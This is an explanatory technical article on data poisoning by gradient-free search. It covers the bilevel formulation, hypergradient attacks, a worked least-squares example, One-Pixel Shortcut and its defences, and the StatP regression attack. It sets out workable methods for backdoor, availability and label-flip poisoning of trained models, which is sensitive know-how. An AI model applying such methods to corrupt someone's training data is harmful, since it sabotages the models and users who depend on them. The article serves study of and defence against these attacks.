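# Data poisoning by gradient-free search

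## Poisoning as a search problem

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training samples so that the trained machine-learning model fails in a way the attacker chose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term for any adversarial attack at the training stage. It dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. The added or altered samples are called poisoned samples, their share of the training set is the poisoning rate, and the model trained on that set is the victim model. Evasion attacks, which are better known, instead alter the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

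Attackers can poison training data because so much of it comes from strangers. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files. PDFRate let users confirm or dispute its classifications, so a patient user could submit wrong labels. NIST also records several large efforts in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt what Gmail's spam filter learned.

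An availability attack lowers the victim's overall accuracy until the model is of little use. Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters this way in 2008. They put long runs of words from legitimate mail into messages that the filter would learn as spam, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. A backdoor attack preserves the model's ordinary behaviour but makes it respond to a trigger, a pattern or transformation that the attacker can later apply to an input. In BadNets (2017), which NIST counts as the first backdoor attack, Gu and colleagues stamped a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as a target class. The classifier then assigned images with the patch to that class. Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and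 colleagues, 2025) also list targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants errors on a few particular test inputs and uses no trigger.

### The bilevel problem

Choosing good poisoned samples is awkward because the attacker has no direct hold on the thing to be changed. The attacker sets some of the data, training turns the data into parameters, and only the parameters do damage. Muñoz-González and colleagues write this as a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation:

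$$D_p^\star \in \arg\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; L\big(D_{val}, \hat w(D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat w(D_p) \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}\big(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w\big)$$

The right-hand part describes the victim's training. $D_{tr}$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned samples, and $w$ is the list of the model's $p$ parameters. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, usually the average error plus a penalty on large parameters, and $\hat w(D_p)$ is the parameters it ends with, given the poison. The left-hand part describes the attacker's problem. $D_{val}$ is clean data that the attacker sets aside, $L$ is the model's loss on it, and $\Phi$ is the set of permitted alterations, for instance pixel values between 0 and 255.

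As written, the formula describes an availability attack. For a backdoor, the attacker replaces the objective on the left with the negative of the loss on a set of triggered inputs, all labeled with the target label. Raising this objective makes the model more likely to predict that label when the trigger is present. To avoid detection, the attacker can add a term that rewards accuracy on clean inputs. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the same change of sign, without a trigger, to make a classifier label the digit 8 as a 3.

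Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, read the formula as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the attacker) moves first and a follower (training) makes the best reply. In this game, the poisoned samples affect the validation loss $L(D_{val}, w)$ only through $w$, so an attacker who holds the model fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to those samples gets zero. Any useful score has to account for how training responds to the poison. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, accordingly treat poisoning methods that are not formulated as bilevel problems as heuristics for solving the bilevel problem.

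### The hypergradient and the inverse Hessian

The hypergradient is the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisoned samples, taken through training. Take a single poisoned sample $x$ with a fixed label, and write $A$ for the attacker's objective. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x A = \nabla_x L + \left(\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L$$

The term $\nabla_x L$ is zero for most models. It is nonzero for a few, such as kernel support vector machines, whose predictions use training points directly. The factor $\nabla_w L$ is easy to compute with ordinary backpropagation, but $\partial \hat w / \partial x$, the shift in the trained parameters when the poisoned sample moves, is hard to compute.

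There is usually no formula for $\hat w$, but the implicit function theorem yields its derivative without one. At the end of training the slope of the training objective is zero:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x, \hat w) = 0$$

If $x$ moves a little, $\hat w$ has to move as well, by just enough to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ expresses that condition:

$$\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L} = 0$$

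Here $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$ is the Hessian, the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the training objective curves around its minimum. If the Hessian has an inverse, solving for $\partial \hat w / \partial x$ and substituting gives

$$\nabla_x A = \nabla_x L - (\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\, \nabla_w L$$

A toy case shows the effect of the inverse Hessian. Suppose the model is one number $w$, and training minimises half the summed squared distance from $w$ to $n$ clean values and one poisoned value $x$, so that $\hat w$ is their mean. The Hessian is $n+1$ and the mixed derivative is $-1$, so $\partial \hat w/\partial x = 1/(n+1)$, which is how far a mean of $n+1$ numbers moves when one of them moves by one unit. Adding clean data increases the curvature, so the same change in $x$ moves $\hat w$ less.

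*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same expression and works it out for support vector machines and logistic regression. To run the attack, the attacker trains the model, computes the hypergradient, moves $x$ a step uphill, projects it back into $\Phi$, and repeats until the objective stops improving.

The Hessian is the computational bottleneck. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, computing and inverting it takes time of order $p^3$ and memory of order $p^2$, where $p$ is the number of model parameters. The largest model they attacked was a convolutional network for handwritten digits with more than 450,000 parameters, which was small even then. Its Hessian would have over 200 billion entries and take up about 800 gigabytes in single precision.

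The attacker can avoid computing the full inverse, because the formula needs only its product with one vector. Conjugate gradient, an iterative method for linear systems, solves $(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})\,v = \nabla_w L$ for $v$ and uses the Hessian only to multiply vectors. The attacker can approximate each product from the difference between two gradients at nearby parameter values. So $k$ iterations take about as long as $2k$ gradient computations over the training set, which for most models means time of order $kp$ per training example. The memory needed is of order $p$. In exact arithmetic $k$ never exceeds $p$, and on a well-behaved problem it is far smaller. But the derivation still assumes that the slope of the training loss is zero, so the attacker must train to high precision before every step. Neural networks seldom reach that precision, because people stop training them early.

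Back-gradient optimisation, the method that Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced to poisoning, gives up the exact minimum. It takes training to be what the computer actually carries out, $T$ steps of gradient descent $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x, w_t)$ with step size $\eta$, and applies the chain rule backwards through those steps. The computation starts at the final parameters with $u = \nabla_w L$ and $g = 0$, and at each step back it updates

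$$g \leftarrow g - \eta\,(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,u, \qquad u \leftarrow u - \eta\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})\,u$$

When the computation reaches the start of training, $g$ equals the indirect part of the hypergradient. The computation again uses the Hessian only to multiply vectors, and its running time grows in proportion to $T$.

The backward pass needs the parameters at every step, and storing them all would mean keeping $T$ copies of the model. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead reconstruct them by running descent in reverse, adding back $\eta$ times the gradient at $w_t$. For plain gradient descent this is approximate, because the exact reverse step needs the gradient at $w_{t-1}$, which is not yet known. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, reject reversal partly for this reason and partly because it causes numerical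 precision problems in practice. They save some states and replay the training between them, which gives exact derivatives but requires a few extra training runs.

Back-gradient poisoning nearly doubled the error of logistic regression on 1,000 digit images at a poisoning rate below 6%. It barely changed the error of the convolutional network in a small test with ten poisoned samples and three digit classes. In the same test, it raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, while randomly flipped labels raised it to 2.1%. So the 2017 work made hypergradients usable on networks but did not show that they did much harm there. Engstrom and colleagues later did much more damage, cutting accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set from 92% to 78%. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) still uses gradient ascent, with the hypergradient computed back through $T$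 training steps. Gradient-free search therefore needs some advantage over these methods to justify its use.

### When derivatives are missing or misleading

Everything above assumes that the attacker can write down $\mathcal{L}$ and differentiate it twice. In the black-box setting of Demontis and colleagues, the attacker knows neither the training data nor the type of classifier. The attacker usually trains a surrogate model on similar data and crafts poisoned samples against it, hoping that they transfer, meaning that they also harm the victim. The attacker can therefore still use derivatives of the surrogate's loss, but not of the victim's own loss. Any feedback from the victim comes as scores or labels.

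Some learners have no useful derivative, even for an attacker who knows them completely. A decision tree, for example, splits its data at thresholds, so a small shift in one training example may change nothing, while a slightly larger one may make the tree split on a different feature. Demontis and colleagues considered gradient-based poisoning of random forests infeasible and knew of no existing attack on them. They could only transfer poison made against other models to the forests, which withstood it rather well.

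Discrete data cause a milder form of the problem. There is no word halfway between two words, and a label is either flipped or left alone. Gradients can still be used. Muñoz-González and colleagues ran their attack on emails coded as 54 binary features, one per word, and Engstrom and colleagues choose training examples by giving each a continuous weight. But the attacker can no longer be sure that a step that looks good in the continuous version will still be good once the values are converted back to permitted ones.

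The shape of the objective can also make gradients less useful. Engstrom and colleagues found that exact derivatives through ordinary training were often infinite and generally no help to an optimiser. They redesigned the training routine so that its outcome varied smoothly with the data. An attacker can do this to a surrogate but hardly to a victim model that someone else trains. Demontis and colleagues found that poison crafted against a surrogate sometimes did more damage than poison crafted with full knowledge of the victim, which they attributed to a smoother surrogate leading the attack to better optima. An objective with many peaks is also hard for gradient-free search. A population of candidates can occupy several peaks at once, but each candidate must be evaluated, and the search may still miss the highest peak.

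### Propose, score, keep

Gradient-free search uses the scores of candidates without computing a derivative of the attacker's objective. The attacker proposes one or more candidate sets of poisoned samples, computes a score, called the fitness, for each, keeps the best, and uses the results so far to choose the next proposals. This continues until the budget runs out or the scores stop improving. Scoring one candidate is called an evaluation. Engstrom and colleagues point out that anyone who tunes a model by trying a grid of settings is already using gradient-free search, because grid search is a crude way to optimise a function that trains a model and returns a number.

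The families differ mainly in how they propose:

- Grid search scores every combination of a few chosen settings, such as each position and brightness of a trigger.
- Random search draws candidates independently, so earlier scores have no influence on later draws.
- Simulated annealing alters one current candidate at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
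- Evolutionary search keeps a population, discards weak members and makes new ones by mutating and recombining the rest; Lu and colleagues note that Liu and Chawla used a genetic algorithm to perturb the training data of a linear classifier as early as 2009.
- In swarm search each candidate moves with a velocity that draws it towards its own best position so far and towards the best position that the group has found.
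- Reinforcement learning trains a policy that assembles a poisoned sample action by action and receives the score as reward; the policy itself may learn by gradients, but they do not pass through the victim's training.

A neighbouring approach estimates a gradient from differences between scores and then climbs it.

### What one evaluation costs

Testing a candidate can take much more computation in a poisoning search than in a black-box attack on a finished model. NIST reports that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, each of which is a single prediction. A poisoned sample has no effect until a model has learned from it, so each evaluation may require a complete retraining. If training takes ten minutes, 1,000 evaluations take about a week on one machine. The scores are also noisy, because training twice on identical data with different random seeds produces different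 models. A search that keeps the best-scoring candidate will therefore sometimes keep one that scored well by chance.

Muñoz-González and colleagues dismissed black-box optimisation of the bilevel problem as "too computationally demanding" for this reason. That seems right for raw images, though hypergradient attacks also retrain at every step. Those of Demontis and colleagues typically converged after about a hundred iterations, each with a line search of up to 20 trial steps. For poisoning, every trial step requires retraining the model, so one poisoned sample could take up to 2,000 training runs. The advantage of the hypergradient is that it gives more information per training run. For a digit image of 784 pixels, it gives 784 slopes at once, whereas a score gives one number, and measuring the same slopes one pixel at a time would take 785 evaluations. This advantage shrinks as the number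 of unknowns falls, so a gradient-free attacker has good reason to search over a handful of trigger settings rather than individual pixels.

The attacker can also make each evaluation cheaper, at some risk to its accuracy.

Retraining the victim gives a candidate's true score. An attacker who relies on feedback from the victim must plant the data, wait for the model to update, and observe the result, so each evaluation is a victim query. Continual updating makes this conceivable, and NIST notes that the attackers in the Gmail case and those who poisoned Microsoft's Tay chatbot relied on such updating. But the victim's owner decides when the model updates, and data from failed candidates may stay in the training set and distort the next score. A researcher who retrains the victim in a laboratory has neither problem, and in those respects studies an easier task.

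Retraining a surrogate takes as much computation as retraining a victim of the same size, but the attacker controls the schedule. The surrogate's score is useful only to the extent that the poison transfers to the victim. In the spam and malware tests of Muñoz-González and colleagues, poison transferred between two linear classifiers with almost no loss of effect. It had less effect on a small neural network, and poison made against the network had much less effect on the linear models. Poison made against logistic regression on digits had no effect on the convolutional network. Demontis and colleagues found that the best surrogates for poisoning mostly match the victim in complexity, which in practice means a similar strength of regularisation, the penalty that keeps parameters small. For evasion they recommend simple surrogates regardless of the target, so experience with evasion is a poor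 guide to choosing a surrogate for poisoning. These experiments all used gradients to craft the poison. A gradient-free search on a surrogate has the same transfer problem, and a long search may worsen it by fitting the poison to peculiarities of the surrogate.

Training the surrogate only part of the way, or not at all, saves most of the cost. Muñoz-González and colleagues got usable hypergradients from runs of 60 to 200 steps, which suggests that short training can carry enough signal, at least for small models. A fixed surrogate goes further. In the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues, which Goldblum and colleagues describe, a pre-trained network $f$ stays frozen and a poisoned image $x$ receives the score

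$$\|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

where lower is better, $x_t$ is the test image that the attacker wants misread, $x_b$ is an innocent-looking training image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The original attack differentiates this expression, but nothing stops an attacker from merely evaluating it, for the price of one pass through the network. The weakness is that a frozen model cannot show how the victim's features will shift during training on the poison. Goldblum and colleagues find the approach well suited to victims that reuse a public pre-trained network, and brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

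Choosing poison by a statistic of the data, without using a model, takes the least computation. In the spam attack of Nelson and colleagues, an attacker with a sample of the victim's legitimate mail could choose words by how often they occurred there. This worked because the filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which itself does little more than count words. There is no reason to expect such a simple statistic to work as well against a deep network.

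Whichever score the attacker picks, the bill follows from one identity:

$$C_{total} = N \times c$$

$N$ is the number of evaluations and $c$ is the average time each one takes. A population of 50 candidates over 40 generations gives $N = 2{,}000$. The search takes two weeks on one machine if each candidate requires a ten-minute retraining, and under four minutes if each is evaluated on a frozen model in a tenth of a second. The time for a mixed scheme is the sum of the times for its stages, so screening all 2,000 candidates on the frozen model and then retraining once for each of the best 20 would take about three and a half hours.

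## Grid and random search: a worked example and the one-pixel shortcut

Grid search and random search are the simplest ways to propose poisoned samples. On a small enough problem, one can work out by hand what each will find and how much computation it will need.

### One poisoned point

Suppose the victim uses least squares to fit a line through the origin, $y = wx$, to three clean points, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). Without poisoning, $w = 1$ and the line passes through every point. The attacker may add one poisoned point $(x, y)$ with both coordinates between 0 and 3, and wants to maximise $A = (w-1)^2$. This is a small availability attack, since the total squared error on the clean points is $14A$.

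Least squares gives the slope as the sum of the products $x_i y_i$ divided by the sum of the squares $x_i^2$, so

$$w = \frac{1 + 4 + 9 + xy}{1 + 4 + 9 + x^2} = \frac{14 + xy}{14 + x^2}, \qquad w - 1 = \frac{x(y-x)}{14 + x^2}$$

The victim's training has an explicit solution here, so the bilevel problem reduces to optimizing an ordinary function of two variables. A poison point has no effect if it lies on the line $y = x$, where it agrees with the clean data, or at $x = 0$, where every line through the origin predicts 0. To do damage, it must lie well away from both lines.

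A grid search with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for each coordinate takes 16 evaluations, each of them one fit. These are the slopes:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| y = 2 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| y = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| y = 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The best candidate is (3,0), with $w = 14/23 \approx 0.61$ and $A \approx 0.153$. It is also the best point in the whole square. Below the line $y = x$, moving right or down always lowers $w$, so the lowest value there is at (3,0), and no point above the line does as much damage.

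An attacker who uses gradient ascent from (1,2) does worse. The derivatives of the slope are

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x} = \frac{14y - 28x - x^2 y}{(14 + x^2)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial w}{\partial y} = \frac{x}{14 + x^2}$$

At (1,2) the partial derivatives of $w$ with respect to $x$ and $y$ are $-2/225$ and $1/15$. The slope is already above 1, so the attacker raises it further by moving the point almost straight up. The point reaches the top edge of the square and slides along it until $\partial w / \partial x = 0$. With $y = 3$, that means $3x^2 + 28x - 42 = 0$, so $x \approx 1.31$. The climb stops there, with $w \approx 1.14$ and $A \approx 0.020$. The corner at (3,0) scores nearly eight times as much, but to reach it the point would have to cross the line $y = x$, where $A$ drops to zero, and an ascent in small steps never lowers $A$.

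How would a random search do? A draw beats the weaker peak only if it pushes the slope below about 0.859, since nothing above the line scores higher than the peak itself. Rearranging the formula for $w$, this means

$$y < 0.859\,x - \frac{1.972}{x}$$

which is possible only for $x$ above 1.515. The area under this curve between 1.515 and 3 is about 1.53, out of 9 for the whole square, so a uniform draw succeeds about 17% of the time. Sixteen draws all fail with probability $0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$. With the same budget as the grid, random search therefore beats this gradient run about 95% of the time.

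The comparison slightly understates how well gradient ascent works, because (1,2) is an unlucky start. Starts below the line make up half of the square and all lead to the corner, so an attacker who ran gradient ascent from five random points would reach the true optimum about 97% of the time. Random draws only get near the optimum. To score at least 90% of the maximum, a draw must land in a region at the corner that covers about 0.11% of the square, and it takes about 2,800 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting that region.

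Luck also helped the grid search. The grid contains the exact optimum only because the optimum is at a corner and the grid includes the corners. If the attacker had placed the same 16 points at the centres of 16 equal cells, the best point would have been (2.625, 0.375), with a slope of 0.72 and about half the score.

### How the grid grows

With five poisoned points, the attacker has ten coordinates to choose. Trying four values for each takes $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ fits. A computer can run that many three-point regressions quickly, but if each fit required ten minutes of retraining, the search would take about 20 years on one machine.

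Most of the million fits are duplicates, because least squares ignores the order of the points. If the attacker may use a point more than once, there are only 15,504 different collections of five grid points. Skipping the duplicates cuts the search from 20 years to about 108 days. The number of collections still grows quickly as the grid gets finer, reaching about 10.4 million with eight values per coordinate instead of four.

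Placing the points one at a time, keeping the best of the 16 positions at each step, reduces the number of fits even more, to 80. In this example it finds the best possible answer, which puts all five points at (3,0) and lowers the slope to $14/59 \approx 0.24$. It works because the best place for each point does not depend on where the others are. An attacker who places points one by one can miss combinations of poisoned samples that do damage only together.

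### What random draws guarantee

Random search has a guarantee that does not mention the number of coordinates at all. Let $q$ be the fraction of candidates that count as good, measured by the chance that one draw lands among them. One draw misses with probability $1 - q$, and the draws are independent, so

$$P(\text{at least one good candidate in } n \text{ draws}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Random search needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the best 5% of candidates, and 299 draws for the best 1%. These counts are the same for one poisoned point as for a thousand. Random draws also test more values of each coordinate than a grid of the same size, so 16 draws try 16 different values of $x$, while the 16-point grid tries four.

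The formula concerns only rank, and a candidate that ranks high among random draws may still not score well. Even with one poisoned point, scores in the best 17% of the square range from 0.020 to 0.153. The problem gets much worse in high dimensions. Suppose that $d$ coordinates each run from 0 to 1, that the optimum lies at a corner, and that the score depends only on the coordinate furthest from its best value. The best fraction $q$ of candidates then fills a smaller cube at that corner, with side $q^{1/d}$. For the best 5%, the side is 0.22 in two dimensions, 0.74 in ten, and 0.996 in the 784 dimensions of a digit image, so a candidate in the top 5% can have a pixel almost as far from its best value as possible.

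So the guarantee is only that random search beats most random candidates, and in high dimension most random candidates are poor. Unlimited draws would eventually come close to the optimum, but a search with a limited budget may end long before then. If all five poisoned points had to land in the small corner region that one point hits about once in 930 draws, a single draw of all five would succeed about once in 700 trillion tries.

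An attacker who wants to poison images with either method therefore needs a description of the poison that takes only a few numbers.

### One-Pixel Shortcut

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave each class of images one pixel position and one colour, and painted that pixel into every training image of the class. They chose the position and colour with a grid search, without training a model.

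The one-pixel shortcut was meant to protect people who publish photographs but don't want others to train models on them. Researchers call images altered to prevent such training "unlearnable examples". In data poisoning terms, the data's owner is the attacker, the unauthorised model is the victim, and the method is an availability attack with a poisoning rate of 100%.

The attack exploits shortcut learning, the tendency of neural networks to rely on any easy feature that predicts the label. If cows mostly appear on grass in the training data, a network may learn to recognise grass. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, had already planted such shortcuts without any search. For each class, they drew a random pattern of pixel values and set those values to maximum brightness. In their weakest version, the pattern covered on average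 22 of the 3,072 values in an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Their networks then reached at most about 40% accuracy on clean images, compared with more than 70% with unaltered training data. Wu and colleagues wanted to know how small a shortcut could be, down to the limit of a single pixel.

Their score works as follows. Take a position $p$ and a target colour $\xi$ with red, green and blue values $\xi_1, \xi_2, \xi_3$, each between 0 and 1. In an image $x$, the distance between the existing pixel and the target colour is

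$$d(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{3} \left| x_c(p) - \xi_c \right|$$

For class $k$, with clean images $\mathcal{D}_k$, the score to maximise is

$$G_k(p, \xi) = \frac{\text{mean of } d(x) \text{ over } \mathcal{D}_k}{\text{variance of } d(x) \text{ over } \mathcal{D}_k}$$

The numerator is large when the new colour differs greatly from the original, and the denominator is small when that difference is similar in every image of the class. Consistency strongly affects the score. For example, a candidate with a mean distance of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 17.8, while one with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores only 9.6.

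Wu and colleagues considered the full problem too hard to solve exactly, so they allowed only the extreme values 0 and 1 in each colour channel, which leaves eight colours. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 positions, so there are 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 candidates per class and 81,920 evaluations for the ten classes. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a colour turns $d$ into $3 - d$ and leaves its variance unchanged. The winning colour therefore changes the pixel by a mean distance of at least 1.5, half of the largest possible change.

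Scoring each class separately keeps the search small, much like placing the five points one at a time. Trying every combination for all ten classes at once would take $8{,}192^{10}$ evaluations, or about $10^{39}$. The drawback of separate scoring is that two classes can receive the same pixel and colour, which would make the shortcut useless for telling them apart.

Evaluating a candidate requires only an average and a variance over the 5,000 training images of a class, so the whole search took about 30 seconds. If every candidate had needed a ten-minute retraining, the search would have taken more than a year and a half. Wu and colleagues spent about half an hour generating error-minimising noise, the leading gradient-based alternative. That method adds faint noise across the whole image, optimised so that a model's training error is already low and the model learns little from the picture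 itself.

### How well the pixel works

ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, reached 94.01% accuracy on clean test images after ordinary training and 15.56% after training on the poisoned set. Random guessing gives 10%. Five other architectures, including two small vision transformers, fell to between 11% and 22%. Error-minimising noise reduced accuracy less than the pixel search did on all six models, leaving them at 20% to 28%. The noise was most effective against ResNet-18, the architecture used to generate it, while the pixel search used no surrogate model. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%.

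Wu and colleagues also checked what the poisoned network had learned. They moved the alterations onto other images and labelled each image by its alteration. The network trained on the one-pixel data gave the matching label 72% of the time, so it was relying mostly on the pixel.

When Wu and colleagues gave each class a random fixed pixel and colour instead of searching for them, accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. A consistent pixel alone thus lowers accuracy by about 43 points, and choosing it well lowers accuracy by another 35, which is good evidence that the score measures something real. A random search that retrained a model for every draw would be a stronger baseline, since with so wide a spread the best of many draws should bring accuracy well below 50%, but it would take far more than 30 seconds.

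When the search chose the pixel's position but the colours were random, accuracy was 46.22%. When each class had a fixed colour but the positions varied, accuracy was 85.34%, so position matters more than colour. When Wu and colleagues computed the score from only 1% of the training images, about 50 per class, accuracy after poisoning the full set was 32.87%. An attacker can therefore choose a useful pixel from a small sample, though a noisier score leads to a worse choice.

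One-Pixel Shortcut thus works against deep networks while scoring candidates with a statistic of the data, the scoring method that takes the least computation. However, the attacker can alter every training image, which is a great advantage. According to *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023), methods of this family need to alter a large part of the training set, for example more than half. An attacker who controls a few per cent of the data could not expect similar results.

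### Adversarial training and other counter-measures

The most striking result concerns adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs each training image in the most harmful way that a fixed bound allows, so that the model learns to ignore small perturbations. This completely undoes error-minimising noise. Wu and colleagues combined the noise and the pixel in a dataset they named CIFAR-10-S, and it is this combination that gives the headline comparison of their abstract, 10.61% accuracy under adversarial training against 83.02% for the noise alone. The pixel does nearly all of the work, since by itself it gives 11.08%. These are their accuracies for ResNet-18, in per cent:

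| Training method | Clean data | Pixel only | Noise only | CIFAR-10-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 | 16.67 |
| Adversarial | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 | 10.61 |
| Adversarial and RandAugment | 85.50 | 44.86 | 85.06 | 46.23 |
| Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 25.83 | 24.38 |
| RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 51.66 | 39.62 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86 | 79.70 | 36.26 | 33.85 |

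Adversarial training failed because its bound let each colour value change by at most 8/255 of its range. The shortcut changes its pixel by half the range or more, so the pixel stayed just as conspicuous. When Wu and colleagues instead bounded the total size of the perturbation, and made the bound large enough, accuracy with the pixel rose to 73.70%. The same training on clean data gave 73.45%, so the defence removed the whole effect of the poison, but accuracy was about 20 points lower than with standard training on clean data.

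Defences that need less computation work better. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image and RandAugment applies random distortions, and both weakened the pixel's effect in the original tests. Attackers can respond by altering more pixels. With RandAugment, accuracy fell from 71.18% with one altered pixel to 46.45% with two and 34.66% with three, but the changes become easier for people to spot.

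Later work found several counter-measures that nearly eliminate the effect. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) reported that simple image compression defeats 12 leading methods of poisoning by small image changes. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) tested defences against the one-pixel attack. Training on the poisoned images gave 16.53% accuracy without a defence, 82.79% after strong JPEG compression, 86.86% after a median filter and 89.73% with Cutout. The median filter gave 86.64% on clean data, so its remaining loss comes from the filtering rather than the poison.

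Blurring, by contrast, did not help. Accuracy was 17.31% with a mean filter and 15.10% with a Gaussian filter. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which discards a single outlier. Mean and Gaussian filters take an average, which spreads the outlier's colour into nearby pixels, and a faint smudge in a fixed place predicts the class as well as a dot does.

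Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed a defence that uses the shortcut's simplicity against it. They first train a linear classifier on the poisoned images. Because one pixel gives away the class, the classifier puts large weights on exactly the altered pixels. They then take a set of perpendicular unit vectors $Q$ that span the classifier's weight vectors, and replace each image $x$ with

$$x - QQ^\top x$$

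which removes everything the linear classifier could see. For ten classes, this costs ten of the 3,072 dimensions of an image. A network trained on the cleaned images reached 87.94%, up from 15.35%, for little more than the cost of fitting the linear model. The defence is much weaker against CIFAR-10-S, where accuracy rose only from 20.11% to 39.43%. A defender who does not know which poison is present would therefore have to try several counter-measures.

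Low accuracy may also understate what the victim has learned. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on the one-pixel data, froze everything but the final layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. The best network reached 47.70% accuracy, compared with 35.97% for a network with random weights retrained the same way, so training on the poisoned data had taught it a little about the images.

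### Where such methods stand in 2026

In *SoK* (short for systematisation of knowledge), Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 works on preventing models from learning data or making them forget it. They group unlearnable-data methods by whether they work through a model's training error, through its internal representations, or directly from the distribution of the data. They class One-Pixel Shortcut as a distribution-based method, among the shortcuts, which they define as gradient-free perturbations that typically rely on a fitness function to identify easily learned patterns.

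They use "gradient-free" for more than search methods. Autoregressive poisoning, which they place under the same heading, generates its patterns by a fixed rule without looking at the data, and another method inserts random tokens into text. Neither method scores a set of candidates and keeps the best, which is what Wu and colleagues did.

Zhang and colleagues also retested six methods, and One-Pixel Shortcut did worse than in the original work. ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 still reached 32.88% accuracy, the highest for any of the six poisons. On 100 ImageNet classes it reached 56.86%, against 63.42% with clean data, so the pixel had little effect. Zhang and colleagues trained with data augmentation and chose their ImageNet classes at random, whereas Wu and colleagues took the first 100. Augmentation probably accounts for much of the difference from the original results, since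 cropping and rescaling a large photograph can shift or remove a single pixel.

The one-pixel poison did better against a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on CIFAR-10. It held accuracy to 22.93%, the lowest of the six poisons, while some gradient-based poisons that had almost destroyed ResNet-18's accuracy left the transformer at 35% or more. One would hope for this result from a search that uses no surrogate. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, four of the five gradient-based poisons did more damage to the same transformer than the one-pixel poison did.

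## Sampling rules and label flips against regression and linear models

The one-pixel search needed a score but no trained model. An attack on a linear model sometimes needs even less, because simple algebra shows roughly where the damaging points lie.

### StatP

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied attacks on linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price or a drug dose, from a weighted sum of features. They scaled every feature and every response to lie between 0 and 1. Their main attack, OptP, follows the hypergradient, and the derivation for ordinary least squares gave them a simple result. Let $A$ be the average squared change in the model's predictions on the clean data, and let the attacker add one point with features $x_c$ and response $y_c$. Then

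$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial y_c} = \frac{2}{n}\big(f(x_c, \theta) - f(x_c, \theta_0)\big)$$

where $f(x_c,\theta)$ is the poisoned model's prediction at that point, $f(x_c,\theta_0)$ is the clean model's, and $n$ is the number of clean points. If the point has already pulled the prediction upwards, raising $y_c$ does more damage, and this stays true all the way to the boundary.

One can say something stronger about the response. With the features fixed, the least-squares parameters change linearly with $y_c$, so the squared error on any clean data is a U-shaped parabola in $y_c$ (or flat), and a U-shaped curve has its highest value at one end of the interval. The attacker therefore loses nothing by trying only 0 and 1. The features come with no such guarantee. In the worked example of the three clean points, the weaker peak on the top edge was at $x \approx 1.31$, well away from any corner.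 But Jagielski and colleagues observed that the most effective points lay near corners in practice, and they built a fast attack, StatP, on that observation:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data, from the data itself or from a similar sample.
2. Draw points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Query the model for its prediction at each rounded point, and set the response to the opposite end of the range.

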